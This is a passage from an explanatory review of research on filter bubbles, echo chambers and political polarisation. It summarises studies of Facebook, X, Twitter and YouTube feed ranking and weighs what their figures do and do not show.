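Dana is in an echo chamber, since 80% of the articles in her feed come from her own side. A random choice of 40 articles would have included about 12 conservative ones. The ranking removed about 4 of these, which is the filter bubble effect. Selective exposure appears in the last step, when she chooses what to read, because conservative articles make up 20% of what she sees but 10% of what she opens. Her friends' influence is harder to label. If she met them at school or at work, politics may have had nothing to do with the friendships. If Facebook suggested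 some of them, software influenced her feed before the ranking did.

If the ranker placed the 4 missing articles low because Dana had skipped similar ones all year, her habits and the software were both necessary for the loss, and it can't sensibly be divided between them. The effect of a particular change can still be predicted. Switching off personalisation would bring the 4 articles back, but Dana's feed would still be 70% liberal.

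### Pariser's argument

The internet activist Eli Pariser introduced the term in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). Goel (2013), in *Popping the Filter Bubble*, retells the story behind it: Pariser, who is on the left, noticed that posts from his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed. He concluded that Facebook had learned his preferences from the links he clicked. His argument can be set out as four premises:

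1. Search engines and social networks use each person's past behaviour to choose what to show them.
2. People click more on material they agree with, so the software shows them more of it and less of everything else.
3. People do not choose this selection and usually cannot see it happening, so they cannot correct for it.
4. People who seldom meet opposing views grow further apart, and democracy depends on their meeting such views.

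Pariser concluded that personalisation threatens democracy, even if nobody at the companies intends it to. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already warned of "information cocoons", but he was mainly concerned with people who chose to isolate themselves. Pariser extended the worry to people who had never asked for a one-sided selection. The claim then grew in public debate, and by 2019 people were using the concept to blame search engines and social media for polarisation in many countries and for the two votes of 2016 (Bruns, *Filter bubble*, 2019).

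Facebook clearly personalised its feed. The extent of Google's personalisation was less clear. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite a 2013 measurement in which personalisation changed about 11% of search results. Many users did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds, which supports Pariser's point that the filtering is invisible. Whether narrow exposure makes people's views diverge is a question for research on polarisation. Facebook's own researchers were the first to run a large-scale test of the claim that software pushes out opposing material.

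### Facebook's study of 10.1 million users

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, studied 10.1 million American adults who stated their political leaning on their profiles. American users shared about 7 million different web links during the six-month study. A text classifier labelled 13% of them "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, as opposed to sport or entertainment. The researchers kept the 226,000 hard-news links that at least 20 users with a stated leaning had shared.

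The study scored each article by the average political leaning of the people who shared it. Fox News articles averaged +0.80 (conservative) and Huffington Post articles −0.65 (liberal). The score describes an article's sharers and does not measure slant in the text. Cross-cutting content, in this study, means articles shared mostly by people on the other political side.

People in the study had 3.8 billion chances to see a hard-news article shared by a friend. The feed showed the article on screen in 903 million of these cases, and users clicked 59 million times.

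If users had received articles from random people on Facebook, about 45% of the hard news reaching liberals and about 40% of that reaching conservatives would have been cross-cutting. Among the articles their friends actually shared, the figures were 24% and 35%, so liberals saw a much larger drop in the other side's news than conservatives did.

The paper reports that ranking made cross-cutting articles 8% less likely than agreeable ones to appear in a liberal's feed and 5% less likely to appear in a conservative's. Among the articles that did appear, liberals were 6% less likely to click a cross-cutting article than an agreeable one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

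These figures are relative, so an 8% reduction lowers a 24% share by about 1.5 percentage points, not 8. Of every 100 articles that a liberal's friends share, 24 are cross-cutting and 76 are not. Reducing the 24 by 8% leaves about 22.1, which is 22.5% of the new total of 98.1. Reducing the 22.1 by a further 6% leaves 20.8, which is 21.5% of the new total of 96.8. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation, which counts politically neutral articles as agreeable.

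| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed (calculated) | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Clicked (calculated) | 21.5% | 29.8% |

Bakshy and colleagues published similar shares on the company's research site: 23%, 22% and 20% for liberals at the last three steps, and 34%, 33% and 29% for conservatives. A summary that the journal *Science* attached to the paper gives much larger reductions, roughly 15% from ranking and 70% from clicking, which do not match the paper's results.

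The paper's best-known conclusion was that individual choices limit people's exposure to opposing content more than algorithms do. The figures support this for conservatives, whose choices reduced cross-cutting articles by 17%, compared with 5% for ranking. They do not support it for liberals, for whom ranking had a slightly larger effect than choice, at 8% compared with 6%.

The study may also have underestimated the influence of ranking. People click less on links further down the feed, so the researchers adjusted the click figures for position to isolate the user's choice. This adjustment is reasonable, but the ranker determines the position. If it tended to place cross-cutting articles lower, it caused some of the lost clicks. The 8% and 5% figures do not include that effect because they measure only whether an article appeared at all.

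Few users were completely cut off from opposing views. Among people whose friends had shared at least one article from each side, 96% saw at least one cross-cutting article in their feeds and 54% clicked on one. For agreeable articles, the figures were 99% and 87%.

### The critics and the reply

Christian Sandvig responded on the day of publication with *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study*, published by Social Media Collective. He first objected to the sample. Only 9% of Facebook users stated a political affiliation, and the researchers could interpret 46% of those statements, which leaves about 4% of users. People who announce their politics on a profile may well treat political news differently from other users, so this selection could have affected the study's result.

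The researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that they had never meant to describe the whole public. They had chosen people with declared politics because the worry about echo chambers was largely about such people. They also put the proportion at 25% of active American adults. Both percentages can be right because they use different totals. Sandvig was counting against all users. If 10.1 million is 25%, the researchers' total was about 40 million, and their study included only people who logged in at least four days a week.

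In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that people with weaker political affiliations had more cross-cutting content at every step. The sample therefore probably made Facebook look more one-sided than it was for the average user. It is less clear whether the ranker treated users outside the sample differently.

Sandvig also thought the comparison between algorithms and choices served to excuse Facebook, which employed all three researchers and funded the study. According to the paper, Facebook placed no restrictions on the study beyond its data policy and ethics review. The researchers published summary data and code but not the ranker or the individual records, so outsiders could check only the later calculations. The conflict of interest seems to have affected the emphasis more than the numbers, since the paper includes the figures that contradict its headline claim for liberals.

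His strongest objection was that ranking and choice can't be compared as separate causes, because users choose from what the ranker has already filtered. He compared the study to asking whether smoking is less dangerous than coal mining when the subjects are coal miners who smoke. As in Dana's case, the ranker also learns from users' earlier choices. A defender could answer that the two steps are still worth measuring separately, because a company can change one of them directly. That is true and justifies reporting the 5% and 8%, but it doesn't justify concluding which cause matters more.

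Messing, one of the researchers, later accepted part of the criticism. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), he wrote that his sentence about individual choices had ignored Facebook's friend recommendations and how the site's design influences what people do there. The omission is serious because friends made by far the largest difference for liberals, and Facebook's software had suggested some of those friends.

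### News reading across the web

Flaxman and colleagues compared Facebook with other routes to the news, using browsing records from people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar in Internet Explorer and agreed to share their data. From 1.2 million users, they selected the 50,383 who had read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces in three months.

The researchers gave each of the 100 most popular news sites a conservative share, meaning the estimated fraction of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. They estimated this from how the site's popularity varied between more and less Republican counties. The New York Times scored 0.31, ABC News 0.48 and Fox News 0.59. A reader's leaning, μ, is the typical score of the sites they read.

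Ideological segregation is the typical distance between the leanings of two readers, i and j, picked at random:

segregation = √( E[(μᵢ − μⱼ)²] ) = √2 · σ

Here E is the average over all pairs of readers, and σ is the standard deviation of readers' leanings. The second step follows because the two readers are independent and each contributes a variance of σ², so their squared difference averages 2σ². Someone who has read only a few articles can look extreme by chance, which would inflate σ. Flaxman and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model that pulls the estimates for such readers towards the average.

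For opinion pieces that people reached through social media, σ was 0.12, which gives a segregation of 0.17, the distance between The New York Times and ABC News.

| Route to the article | Segregation, news | Segregation, opinion | Share of news reading | Share of opinion reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct visit to a news site | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% | 67% |
| Social media and web e-mail | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% | 10% |
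| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% | 23% |
| News aggregator | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

For ordinary news, how readers reached an article made little difference to how far apart they were politically. Readers of opinion pieces were clearly further apart when they arrived through social media, and furthest apart when they arrived through a search engine. The result for opinion pieces fits Pariser's argument.

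But social media and search also brought readers a larger share of material from the other side than direct visits did. To measure this, Flaxman and colleagues classed the most liberal third of the sites as left-leaning and the most conservative third as right-leaning. They then calculated how much of each person's reading from these partisan sites came from the side they read less. This share was low, at under 20% for every route and under 5% for readers away from the political centre.

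Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Segregation measures how far apart different people's averages are, while the opposing share describes the mix within one person's reading. Suppose two readers, Ruth and Carl, each read ten articles. When they go directly to a site, Ruth always reads CNN (0.42) and Carl always reads NBC News (0.50). Their averages are 0.08 apart, and neither reads anything from the other's site.

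Now suppose they follow links on social media instead. Ruth reads eight articles from the Huffington Post (0.35) and two from Fox News (0.59), an average of about 0.40. Carl reads eight from Fox News and two from the Huffington Post, an average of about 0.54. Their reading is more varied than before, since each gets a fifth of their articles from a site the other prefers. But it is also more partisan, and the gap between their averages has grown to 0.14.

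The direct visitors in the study behaved much like the first version of Ruth and Carl. Most people (78%) got most of their news from one publication, and 94% got it from at most two. Flaxman and colleagues concluded that nearly all the readers were in echo chambers, mainly because they went directly to their favourite sites. Those visits involved no social media ranker. Only about 1 in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to a substantive news article, so in 2013 Facebook had little opportunity to narrow people's news reading.

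The study cannot show why segregation was higher through social media. Ranking, like-minded friends and the reader's choice of links could each have contributed. Causes are similarly hard to separate in search, because someone who types "obamacare" gets different articles from someone who types "health care reform", even if the search engine has no data about either of them. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports that Robertson and colleagues concluded from later audits of Google Search that users' choices played the larger role.

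### The state of the debate in 2016 and 2017

In a March 2016 review, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded that no empirical evidence justified strong worries about filter bubbles. They distinguished self-selected personalisation, in which people choose their own sources, from pre-selected personalisation, in which a website or its software chooses for them. Fairly extensive research had linked self-selection to more extreme views and gaps in political knowledge, but the effects were small, partly because even people with partisan tastes usually saw mainstream news as well. In Europe, most people still got their news from traditional sources, above all public-service television.

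The review had much less evidence on selection by software, and it reported that nobody had yet studied the effects comprehensively. It was reassuring partly because the technology was still weak. News sites had only begun to personalise, and people clicked on only 0.1% to 0.5% of targeted advertisements, which suggested that companies predicted interests badly. The reviewers conceded that people might instead be sceptical of advertisements. In any case, a ranker can change what people see without predicting individual clicks accurately, as long as it is somewhat better than chance at judging which of two items will get more clicks.

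The reviewers warned that problems could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main news source. Instagram had announced its ranked feed two weeks before the review came out, and YouTube described its neural ranker later that year. The review is best read as a finding that evidence was missing, with a sensible warning against panic.

Surveys suggested that social media could also broaden people's news. Fletcher and Nielsen, in *Are people incidentally exposed to news on social media?*, used survey data from four countries to study people who used Facebook, YouTube or Twitter for other reasons. They found that these people came across news there. The effect was larger for young people and for those with little interest in news, who may see news in a relative's post even if they never buy a newspaper.

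In 2017, the Reuters Institute's *Social Media and Incidental Exposure* reported that 36% of social media users agreed that they often saw news from sources they wouldn't normally use, while 27% disagreed. These figures don't show that the extra news came from the other political side. Someone who has read only The New York Times and now also sees the Huffington Post has a new source with similar politics.

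In *Echo Chambers on Facebook* (2016), Walter Quattrociocchi, Antonio Scala and Cass Sunstein studied how Italian and American users engaged with science pages and conspiracy theory pages. Users formed separate groups around one kind of page or the other, accepted claims that confirmed their beliefs and mostly ignored attempts to refute those claims.

This is good evidence of echo chambers among people who are active on such pages. It is compatible with Facebook's own study because it is based on likes and comments, and people can see an opposing article without reacting to it. People who follow conspiracy pages are also an unusual group. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed the separation mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's beliefs, so their result is much closer to selective exposure than to Pariser's filter bubble.

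### Facebook's data from 2020

Facebook later gave academics far more access. In a joint project on the 2020 American election, outside researchers had the final say over the analysis, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, could not block publication. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data for 208 million American users, so the objection about self-declared partisans no longer applied. Like the earlier Facebook study, it compared the political news that could have reached people with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with.

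They found high segregation, which increased at each step. They also found a large group of news sources with an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. Most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false circulated in that group. The segregation scores use a different scale from those of Flaxman and colleagues, running from 0, where liberals and conservatives all use the same source, to 1, where they have no sources in common.

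The reported increase in segregation after ranking led to a dispute about measurement. Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, pointed out that it appeared when the researchers compared whole websites, but not when they compared individual pages. Suppose liberals watch one YouTube video and conservatives watch another. Comparing websites gives a segregation of 0, since everyone visited YouTube, while comparing pages gives 1. Pages are the better unit, and Messing notes that González-Bailón and colleagues warned in their own paper that counting by website understates segregation.

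Messing suggests that links to sites with mixed content, such as YouTube, may have ranked poorly for some other reason. Links to plainly partisan sites would then have made up a larger share of the feed, and a comparison by website would show more segregation even if the individual pages were no more partisan than before.

González-Bailón and Lazer answered that the overall result for pages concealed effects in opposite directions. Ranking increased segregation for posts from friends and from Facebook Pages (the public profiles of organisations and celebrities), but greatly reduced it for posts from Facebook Groups. Ranking also increased segregation among people strongly interested in politics, and enlarged the cluster of articles with uniformly conservative audiences.

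The two sides mostly accept the same figures. Messing has the stronger argument about whether ranking made political news on Facebook more segregated overall, but González-Bailón and Lazer are right that it did for some users and some kinds of post. The increase for friends' posts is also the result most comparable with the 2015 study, which covered only links that friends had shared.

Groups and Pages mattered more than the ranking. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Researchers find that aspects of Facebook's design contribute to ideological segregation* quotes the researchers as writing that Groups and Pages contributed "much more to segregation and audience polarization than users". People choose to join Groups and follow Pages, though often after Facebook recommends them, and neither Facebook study measured the effect of these recommendations.

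*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), another study from the project, measured how common echo chambers were by estimating the political leaning of users and of the friends, Pages and Groups whose posts they saw. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones, with the rest coming from sources near the middle. About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, while 23.1% got less than a quarter from them. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was news, so most posts from like-minded sources were presumably about everyday life rather than politics.

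The researchers also ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of some volunteers for three months. The like-minded share fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Cross-cutting sources filled only a little of the space, and politically mixed ones filled more. Most people follow few accounts from the other side, so a ranker has little opposing material to promote, even if its operators want more variety.

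The most direct test for a filter bubble is to switch the ranking off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some consenting users a chronological feed during the same election. According to Messing, Facebook's ranking showed people more from both like-minded and cross-cutting sources than the chronological feed did, and less from sources in the middle. It showed them less political content from like-minded sources. Messing adds that Facebook's ranker did not favour political material, so the result may not apply to a ranker that does, and the 2016 feed may have been different.

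In an experiment on Twitter, Milli and colleagues found a larger share of political tweets from the reader's opponents in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one. This contradicts the second premise of Pariser's argument, that ranking by past behaviour pushes out opposing material. People also reply to posts that annoy them, and the ranker counts those replies, whereas Pariser assumed that people mostly respond to what they agree with.

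## Polarisation of opinion and of feeling

A narrow feed polarises people only if it changes their opinions or their feelings about the other side. Most of the evidence available in 2016 and 2017 concerned the internet as a whole. Experiments on feed ranking came later, and their results conflict.

### Opinions, feelings and news diets

Writers in this debate use "polarisation" to mean several things. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' opinions on policy, such as Republicans' and Democrats' opinions on the minimum wage. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other political side. Ideological segregation, which Flaxman and colleagues measured, is the distance between people's news sources, and it can exist even when their views are the same.

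Surveys often measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, take the gap between each person's ratings of their own party and the other one, average it within each party and add the two averages:

affective polarisation = average of (D − R) among Democrats + average of (R − D) among Republicans

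Here D and R are a person's ratings of the Democratic and Republican parties. If everyone rates their own party at 75 and the other at 40, the measure is 35 + 35 = 70. If ratings of the other party then fall to 25, the measure rises to 50 + 50 = 100, even if nobody has changed their mind about the minimum wage.

In 1960, about 5% of Republicans and Democrats in the United States said they would be displeased if their child married someone from the other party. By 2010, nearly half of Republicans and more than 30% of Democrats were unhappy at the idea. But the evidence that voters' policy views have moved apart is mixed, according to *The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2017).

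Parties can also move apart on an issue without anyone changing their opinion. Suppose 50 of 100 voters want stricter gun laws and 50 don't, and each of two parties has 25 of each, so the parties don't differ. If people then switch parties until one has all the supporters and the other all the opponents, the parties differ completely. Political scientists call this sorting. It makes survey trends hard to interpret, because a growing gap between the parties doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

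### Why a narrow feed might harden views

The argument that recommendation polarises users assumes that ranking narrows what people see and that narrow exposure hardens their views. The evidence for the first assumption is weak, at least for ranking on its own. The second still matters, because friends and personal choice make the news many people see one-sided regardless of ranking.

Lelkes and colleagues describe two ways one-sided material could have this effect. It could persuade people to take more extreme positions or to dislike the other side's politicians and supporters. It could also remind them which side they are on, so that someone who opens Fox News for celebrity gossip may come away feeling more Republican without having read an argument.

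There is also reason to doubt the premise, because a balanced feed could raise hostility too. People tend to interpret facts in ways that protect what they already believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and a balanced feed gives them more opposing claims to resent. On the other hand, a large body of research on contact between groups finds that meeting opponents can weaken stereotypes. But most of that research concerns people meeting in person, which is very different from reading a politician's post.

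### Polarisation among people who were seldom online

If social media were the main cause of polarisation, one would expect its heaviest users to have polarised fastest. Boxell and colleagues tested this using face-to-face interviews from 1996 to 2012 in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They combined nine existing measures of polarisation into an index. Some were about feelings, such as the thermometer gap, and others were about opinions or voting, such as how consistently people took liberal or conservative positions on seven questions.

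In 2012, about 80% of Americans aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with less than 20% of those aged 75 and over. But the polarisation index had risen by only 0.05 points among adults under 40, compared with 0.38 among the oldest group and 0.18 overall. Eight of the nine measures grew more among the old than the young. The researchers found a similar pattern when they predicted internet use from more characteristics than age alone.

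The three economists later added data from the 2016 election and summarised the results in a research brief for the Cato Institute. A revised index of eight polarisation measures had risen by 28% in 20 years, and the increase was twice as large among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39. They also found that, compared with earlier Republican candidates, Donald Trump did as well or better among the groups least likely to be online, and as well or worse among the groups most likely to be online.

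Social media may, however, affect older people indirectly. Younger relatives could pass on their hostility in conversation. Politicians and broadcasters could also become more extreme to suit an online audience, and older people would then see the result on television. Gentzkow himself mentions this second route in an essay for Stanford's alumni magazine. Alternatively, social media might affect its few older users much more strongly than its younger ones.

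Some of these explanations are hard to believe given the size of the changes. Polarisation rose by 0.38 points among the old and 0.05 among the young, so if the old became more polarised by talking to the young, their rise was more than seven times as large as that of the people who influenced them. If the rise came only from older people who used social media themselves, who were fewer than a fifth of the group, polarisation among those users must have increased by at least 1.9 points. The economists say such effects are possible but would need to be quite large compared with the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause.

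Television is the most plausible route, since it doesn't require the young to polarise first. Social media would then have a role in polarisation, but a different one from that in the argument about narrow feeds, because a 76-year-old watching the evening news sees the same broadcast as every other viewer, and no recommender has chosen it for them.

The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that people's own use of social media was the main cause of American polarisation. It provides almost no evidence about the effects of ranking, because the working paper's data end in 2012, when Twitter and Instagram still used chronological feeds, and its comparison covers every use of the internet, including e-mail.

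### Broadband and hostility between parties

Lelkes and colleagues asked whether faster internet access made people more hostile, and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Simply comparing people with and without broadband would be misleading, because early buyers differed from others in income, age and education. The researchers needed something that affected access but had no other connection with politics.

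The researchers used differences in state laws on rights of way, which governed how much local authorities could charge or obstruct companies that wanted to lay cables under public land. Looser laws made networks cheaper to build, so more companies offered broadband. The researchers combined an existing index, which scored each state's laws on 52 indicators, with federal records of the number of providers in each county. They then compared partisan feelings in telephone surveys from the 2004 and 2008 elections, using answers from 114,803 people who supported or leaned towards a party. This method, called instrumental variables, uses only the part of the difference in broadband access that the laws explain.

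This method works only if the laws did not affect hostility other than through broadband. The researchers found no relation between the laws and a state's ideology, the party of its governor, its income or its education. The laws were also not associated with greater hostility in 2000, before broadband was common.

The researchers measured hostility as the gap between people's ratings of their own party's presidential candidate and the other party's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every state had adopted the loosest laws, average hostility would have been about 0.67 instead of 0.65. Moving from the county with the fewest broadband providers to the one with the most raised hostility by about 0.07, half the difference associated with strong political interest. The researchers repeated the analysis using terrain, since cable is harder to lay on steep ground. Combining terrain with the laws gave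 a smaller estimate of about 0.04.

The suspected cause is that people with faster connections read more of everything, which involves no algorithm. Suppose someone reads 20 articles a week that favour their party and 10 that favour the other. If a faster connection doubles their reading, the figures become 40 and 20. The proportions stay the same, but the surplus of friendly articles grows from 10 to 20. In browsing records from 2004, people with broadband viewed about twice as much partisan material as those with dial-up. This comparison does not use the laws, however, so people with a strong appetite for news may have been more likely to buy broadband.

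These results are compatible with those of Boxell and colleagues. Broadband could have made Americans slightly more hostile while other causes accounted for most of the rise in hostility, especially among older people. By the estimates in *The Hostile Audience*, the spread of broadband between 2000 and 2008 added about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. Ranking could not have contributed much to that increase, because Facebook introduced its ranked feed only in 2009.

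### Paying people to follow the other side

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested the second premise more directly by widening people's exposure to see whether their views softened. In late 2017, they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post.

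The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations, campaign groups and other prominent figures on the opposing side. Participants answered ten policy questions beforehand and afterwards, which gave each person a score from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative).

Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02, which is too little to distinguish from chance. These averages include people who turned the offer down, and only 57% of Republicans accepted. Among Republicans who followed the account throughout, the estimated shift was 0.19. It was 0.60 among the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about its tweets. This last estimate is probably too high, because it depends on the assumption that the account had no effect on people who read many of the tweets but missed a question.

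The experiment contradicts the simple premise that more contact with the other side moderates people, but it doesn't show that a one-sided feed would have moderated them. Bail and colleagues could not identify why Republicans reacted as they did. Republicans may have reacted to the opposing views, to seeing more political content of any kind, or to the prominent people the account retweeted, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters. People who choose to follow an opponent may also react differently from people paid to do so.

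By contrast, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month experiment on Facebook in which news from the opposing side reduced affective polarisation. Participants in that experiment saw content from news outlets, while those in Bail's saw mainly political voices. Bail's team also asked about policy rather than feelings, and someone may move further from the other party's policies while disliking its supporters less.

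Neither experiment tested a ranking algorithm. The Twitter study changed whom people followed, not the software, so its result is better evidence about a proposed remedy for filter bubbles than about the harm they might do. A platform that responded to the criticism of 2016 by adding prominent political opponents to everyone's feed might have increased polarisation.

### Facebook's internal work on divisiveness

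After the 2016 election, some Facebook staff studied the company's own ranker. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2020 that a slide from a 2018 presentation to executives read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." According to the slide, without a change, the software would show users more and more divisive material to win their attention and keep them on the site.

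The same report described a team called Common Ground, which looked for ways to reduce hostility between users. The team saw the problem as users vilifying their opponents, and did not want to change people's opinions or stop them from disagreeing. It suggested that if two members of a parenting group started fighting about vaccines, for example, moderators could move the argument to a temporary subgroup. It also suggested recommending a wider range of groups. The team warned that some of its ideas would reduce engagement, and called them "antigrowth". Executives worried that such measures were paternalistic, and the company set most of this work aside.

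Facebook disputed the account. Guy Rosen, who led its integrity work, said the newspaper had picked out a few rejected proposals and ignored what the company had done. He pointed to Facebook's 2018 decision to favour posts from friends and family, its measures against clickbait and its funding of outside research on polarisation.

The reply is fair about the proposals, since every company rejects ideas from its staff. But the 2018 decision is a weak defence, because the same change rewarded posts that drew long comments, including angry ones. The slide shows what informed employees believed about the ranker. It doesn't measure users' opinions or feelings, and the company did not publish the research behind it, so it can't show whether divisive posts made people more divided.

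### Switching Facebook's ranking off

The joint project on the 2020 election tested whether ranked feeds affect polarisation. Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. After three months, the researchers found no detectable change in polarisation of opinions or feelings.

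Nyhan and colleagues tested the premise about narrow exposure more directly by cutting like-minded posts by about a third in the feeds of some of their 23,377 volunteers. These volunteers saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. They also reacted to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts that remained, which partly offset the change.

News diets had become less one-sided, but none of the eight measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure. The result did not depend on how political or one-sided a person's feed had been beforehand.

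These experiments are strong, but they changed the feeds of people who had already used ranked feeds for years. Most participants had chosen their friends and formed their opinions during that time. If an echo chamber has already persuaded someone, three months of slightly more varied posts may not undo it. Facebook had also introduced emergency measures against inflammatory and false posts around the election, so its default feed may have been milder than normal during the experiments.

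### Switching X's ranking on

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested switching in both directions. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited active American users and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one.

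Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching the ranking on moved political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. These users were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Among users who were already on the ranked feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

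The accounts that people followed may explain this. X's ranker showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some of those who had just switched it on began to follow such accounts. The researchers found that, in a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher for these users than for people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off after years of using it therefore still sees much of what it introduced.

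This could explain why switching off Facebook's ranking had no effect on attitudes. It also makes the X experiment a closer match for 2016, when Twitter and Instagram moved people from chronological feeds to ranked ones. The match is still far from perfect, because X's owner, ranker and users had all changed. The people who still used the chronological feed in 2023 had also deliberately chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than other users. Gauthier and colleagues found that these measured differences did not explain the result, but could not rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

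The shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, which would widen the gap between the parties. An equal shift by everyone would have left the gap unchanged. The sample was too small to establish the difference between the groups reliably. If the difference is real, X's ranker increased issue polarisation without making people like the other side any less.

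### Reranking hostile posts

A ranker could also polarise people without narrowing their exposure, by showing them the most hostile posts from either side. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Their browser extension intercepted a person's ranked feed, used a language model to score the political posts, and rearranged them before the person saw them.

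The model checked each post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds at the start. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one random group for a week. In a separate experiment, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

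| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100 scale) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The degrees are points on the feeling thermometer. The researchers compare the effects to about three years of the long-term growth in American partisan hostility. This gives a sense of scale, but a shift measured the day after a one-week experiment may fade, whereas the national trend has lasted for decades. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

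Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes made no significant difference to time on the site, likes or reposts. X could apparently have shown people much less hostility without losing much engagement, though a larger study might have found a small drop.

This is the clearest evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, but it doesn't show that X's own ranking had made them more hostile. That would require comparing X's ranking with an alternative, such as a chronological feed, which also contains plenty of hostility. Milli and colleagues found tweets attacking the other side only moderately more common in Twitter's ranked timeline than in its chronological one. Turning off the ranking therefore removes far less hostility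 than Piccardi's extension did, which may be why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feeling.

It is uncertain how much a given amount of hostility changes feelings. Adding 23% more hostile posts changed them about as much as removing 91% of such posts. Perhaps posts that attack the other side on the reader's behalf have an especially strong effect, or the similar averages are a coincidence, since both confidence intervals almost reach zero.

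### Short sessions on an imitation of YouTube

By the end of the decade, YouTube's recommendations worried people more than any other platform's, but outsiders could not change how it ranked videos. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and recommendations, and altered the recommendations at random. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total.

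In the first three, participants watched one video and then chose each following video from four suggestions. In the balanced version, two suggestions came from each side of the issue. In the slanted version, three came from the same side as the video the person had just watched. Participants could also skip videos, as they would at home. A session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and a survey followed.

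The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on opinions about the issue, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. The fourth experiment, which gave people fixed sequences of increasingly extreme videos, also had no substantial effect on attitudes.

The experiment tested a small change in what people watched. Over four choices, a viewer choosing at random would pick an average of 2 videos from the side they started on with balanced recommendations and about 2.5 with slanted ones. A viewer who always preferred one side could find videos from that side in either system. That is partly realistic, because people have choices on YouTube as well. The first video did affect the views of moderates, which shows that the survey could detect persuasion.

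Liu and colleagues warn that they cannot exclude effects from years of viewing or on a small number of susceptible people. But they made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's were, so their result is some evidence that an evening of one-sided suggestions did not noticeably polarise the average viewer, even before the company changed its ranker in 2019.

### Why the experiments disagree

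| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on opinions | Effect on feelings towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
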